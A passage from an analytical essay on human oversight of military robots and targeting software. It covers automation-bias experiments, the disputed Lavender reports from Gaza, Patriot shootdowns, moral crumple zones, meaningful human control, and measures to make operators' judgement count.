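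Rejecting correct information from a machine can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Together, the experiments suggest that automation bias is strong when people are unsure and cannot check, and much weaker when they can check and have some skill. They do not show how often this bias would cause a wrongful shot in war.

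Most of the robots in Iraq and Gaza gave no advice. An operator cannot defer to a PackBot about whether an object is a bomb, because the robot does not make that assessment. The experiments are more relevant to alerts from fence sensors, software that picks out people for an operator to look at, and lists of targets. But operators also receive advice from people. In the nine-country survey, participants were most likely to switch their answers when the advice came from a human analyst whom the researchers had described as well tested. An operator may find it as hard to doubt an intelligence officer as to doubt software.

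### Lavender and the freedom to say no

The best-known claim about hurried approval in Gaza concerns Lavender, Israeli software that helped compile lists of suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers as saying that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an air strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The IDF denied using artificial intelligence to identify people as terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

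Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. But both explanations could be true, because commanders can set a low threshold, which puts more innocent people on the list, and analysts can also check the names too quickly. Records of how long each check took and how many names the analysts rejected would help resolve the dispute.

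Lavender selected targets and did not control robots. It matters here because an operator may receive a target that someone else chose from a list like Lavender's. The operator can then rely on that person's approval, but the person may have reviewed the target only briefly, and the operator can't tell how briefly from a video of the target's house.

Having time to refuse also does little for a soldier who doesn't feel free to refuse. The experiments did not test this, since participants had no commander and faced no punishment for disagreeing. Operators at the Gaza towers reportedly never refused, but that doesn't show whether they felt free to.

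People do sometimes hold back, though. On 7 October, Israeli helicopter pilots held their fire on a stolen Humvee because it might have contained hostages, and in 2025 a Ukrainian unit stopped its attack when two Russians held up a cardboard sign. These cases are good evidence that a person can notice something a fixed rule would have missed. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because a mistaken shot that an operator might have refused to take is much less likely to make the news.

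### Someone to hold responsible

Having a human in the loop guarantees that there is somebody to blame, but not that it is the right person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of a complex system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control takes most of the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

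One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse, but the designers had left out the indicator, and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

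The second Patriot shootdown followed a similar course. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not called off the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, arguing that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The board had some grounds for its recommendation, since a Patriot operator can destroy a missile in flight and the board believed there had been enough evidence to justify doing so. But reprimanding the director would not have addressed the decision to combine standby launchers with automatic mode.

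Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea. Someone who drives a tele-operated robot, watches a clear picture and knowingly shoots a civilian has a great deal of control and deserves the blame. Blame is more likely to be misplaced when the operator relies on a commander's choice of target or on software that nobody has explained to him. The need to prove intent protects such an operator in court, but it may also mean that nobody can be convicted.

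Philosophers have therefore tried to define when control is good enough to support responsibility. The most detailed attempt, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), argues that a person can be in the loop and still lack control, for instance if he only presses a button when a light comes on. It sets two conditions for meaningful control, which apply to the whole system of people and machines.

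They call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If children were at the target, for example, the system would have to detect them and the attack would have to stop. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work, but researchers found that it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

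The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame that person for those effects. This condition is meant to identify who is to blame and also to prevent harm, because someone who understands the system and feels responsible for it has a reason to step in early.

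Suppose an operator detonates an explosive vehicle beside a house while a family is hiding in a back room that no camera or other source can reveal. The explosion would have happened whether or not they were there, so the system does not track their presence, even though a person pressed the button. The tracing condition may still be satisfied if the commander ordered the attack understanding that the camera could not see inside, which makes it easier to hold the commander responsible but does not protect the family.

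Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, under their theory, a commander can have meaningful human control over a deliberate war crime, because the weapon responds to his reasons even though they are bad. The theory also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Control can come from careful decisions made earlier, although they doubt that existing military procedures ensure that commanders understand complex weapons well enough. The case for requiring a human to approve every shot therefore needs a further argument, for example that only a person at the scene, or watching it, will notice a surrender.

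Another open question is whose reasons the system should track. An officer who wants to destroy every house on a street and an operator who wants to spare the occupied ones would judge the same vehicle differently. The law of war partly settles the question because it makes some reasons binding, whatever the officer wants.

### Does distance make killing easier?

Philip Alston feared that remote operators would develop a "PlayStation mentality", while supporters of SWORDS hoped that an operator out of danger would wait before firing. Some evidence supports each view, but hardly any of it compares soldiers with robot operators.

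In Stanley Milgram's classic obedience experiments of the early 1960s, volunteers were more likely to refuse to harm a man when they were closer to him. Milgram told them to give the man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65 per cent went to the highest level when the man was in another room, 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

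A robot's operator can see the target through a camera, while Milgram's volunteers in the next room could not see the man at all. A good camera may show a face more clearly than a rifleman would see it at 300 metres, and the operator may have to watch what happens after the shot. Physical distance can therefore make it easier to shoot while the view makes it harder. Holbrook's participants, who saw only a screen, were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". The researchers take this as a sign of reluctance to kill, even in a simulation.

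The argument for controlling robots from a distance is that fear causes mistakes. The crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado thought they were under attack, and the crew of the Vincennes were under great stress when they misjudged an airliner. Both crews believed they might be about to die. An operator several kilometres away does not have that fear, though he may be afraid for the soldiers the robot is protecting.

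However, more time does not guarantee a better decision. Holbrook's participants were safe and could look at the last image for as long as they liked, but this gave them no new information, and they still gave in more often than not to a robot that answered at random. Extra time probably helps an operator who can move the camera, call a colleague or wait for the man to put down whatever he is carrying. It helps much less if the commander uses the operator's safety as a reason to give him more robots to watch.

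Distance probably reduces shots fired out of fear. It is uncertain whether it also weakens the reluctance to kill, because the evidence comes mainly from experiments with civilians and anecdotes about soldiers who treated a vehicle like a toy. The effect may differ between a lookout who watches the same fields every day and an operator who receives a new target every few minutes.

### What would strengthen the human's part

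The accidents give a direct reason to make the controls show which mode a weapon is in and what the next command will do. If the tactical director's order had triggered a warning that a ready launcher would fire at once, the F/A-18 might have survived. The operators at Three Mile Island also acted on a display that left out what they most needed to know. Two accidents are limited evidence, but clear displays are cheap and it is hard to think of a serious objection to them.

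Designers can also try to protect the operator's judgement from the machine's influence, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see any advice. There is little reason to rely on this alone, because in all the experiments participants answered first and many still changed their answers. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberate thought, or showing the advice only if the operator asks for it. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the participants were planning healthy meals, so the result may not apply to military decisions.

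Letting operators check the software's output for themselves may be more useful. If the software marks a man as armed, it could show the frames in which it detected the weapon, so that the operator can see whether the object is a rake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. The same research suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can backfire by making people trust the system without understanding it.

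Telling trained users how well a system has performed in tests seems to help them. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the advice came from an extensively tested source as when it came from one still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. An armed force would have to report the test results honestly, including the conditions in which the system does badly, or the information would strengthen misplaced trust.

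Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking. Hawley recommends training on hard cases for the same reason, and wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He blames short courses and moving soldiers to other jobs before they become expert.

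A second person can catch many mistakes, as the arithmetic of the 59 suspects suggests, but only with a separate source of information and the authority to say no. The Air Force imposed such a check on the Patriot batteries after the second shootdown by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the invasion, and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley says that requests for permission would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile, but luckily none came.

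Armies could test whether their operators ever refuse to fire. They could add staged cases to exercises, such as an unarmed man with a long tool or an order to fire at someone who has surrendered, and count how many operators hold their fire. They could also log how long operators and commanders took to decide on real targets, and whether anyone objected. If a unit approves every target, including the staged ones, its human in the loop provides little check.
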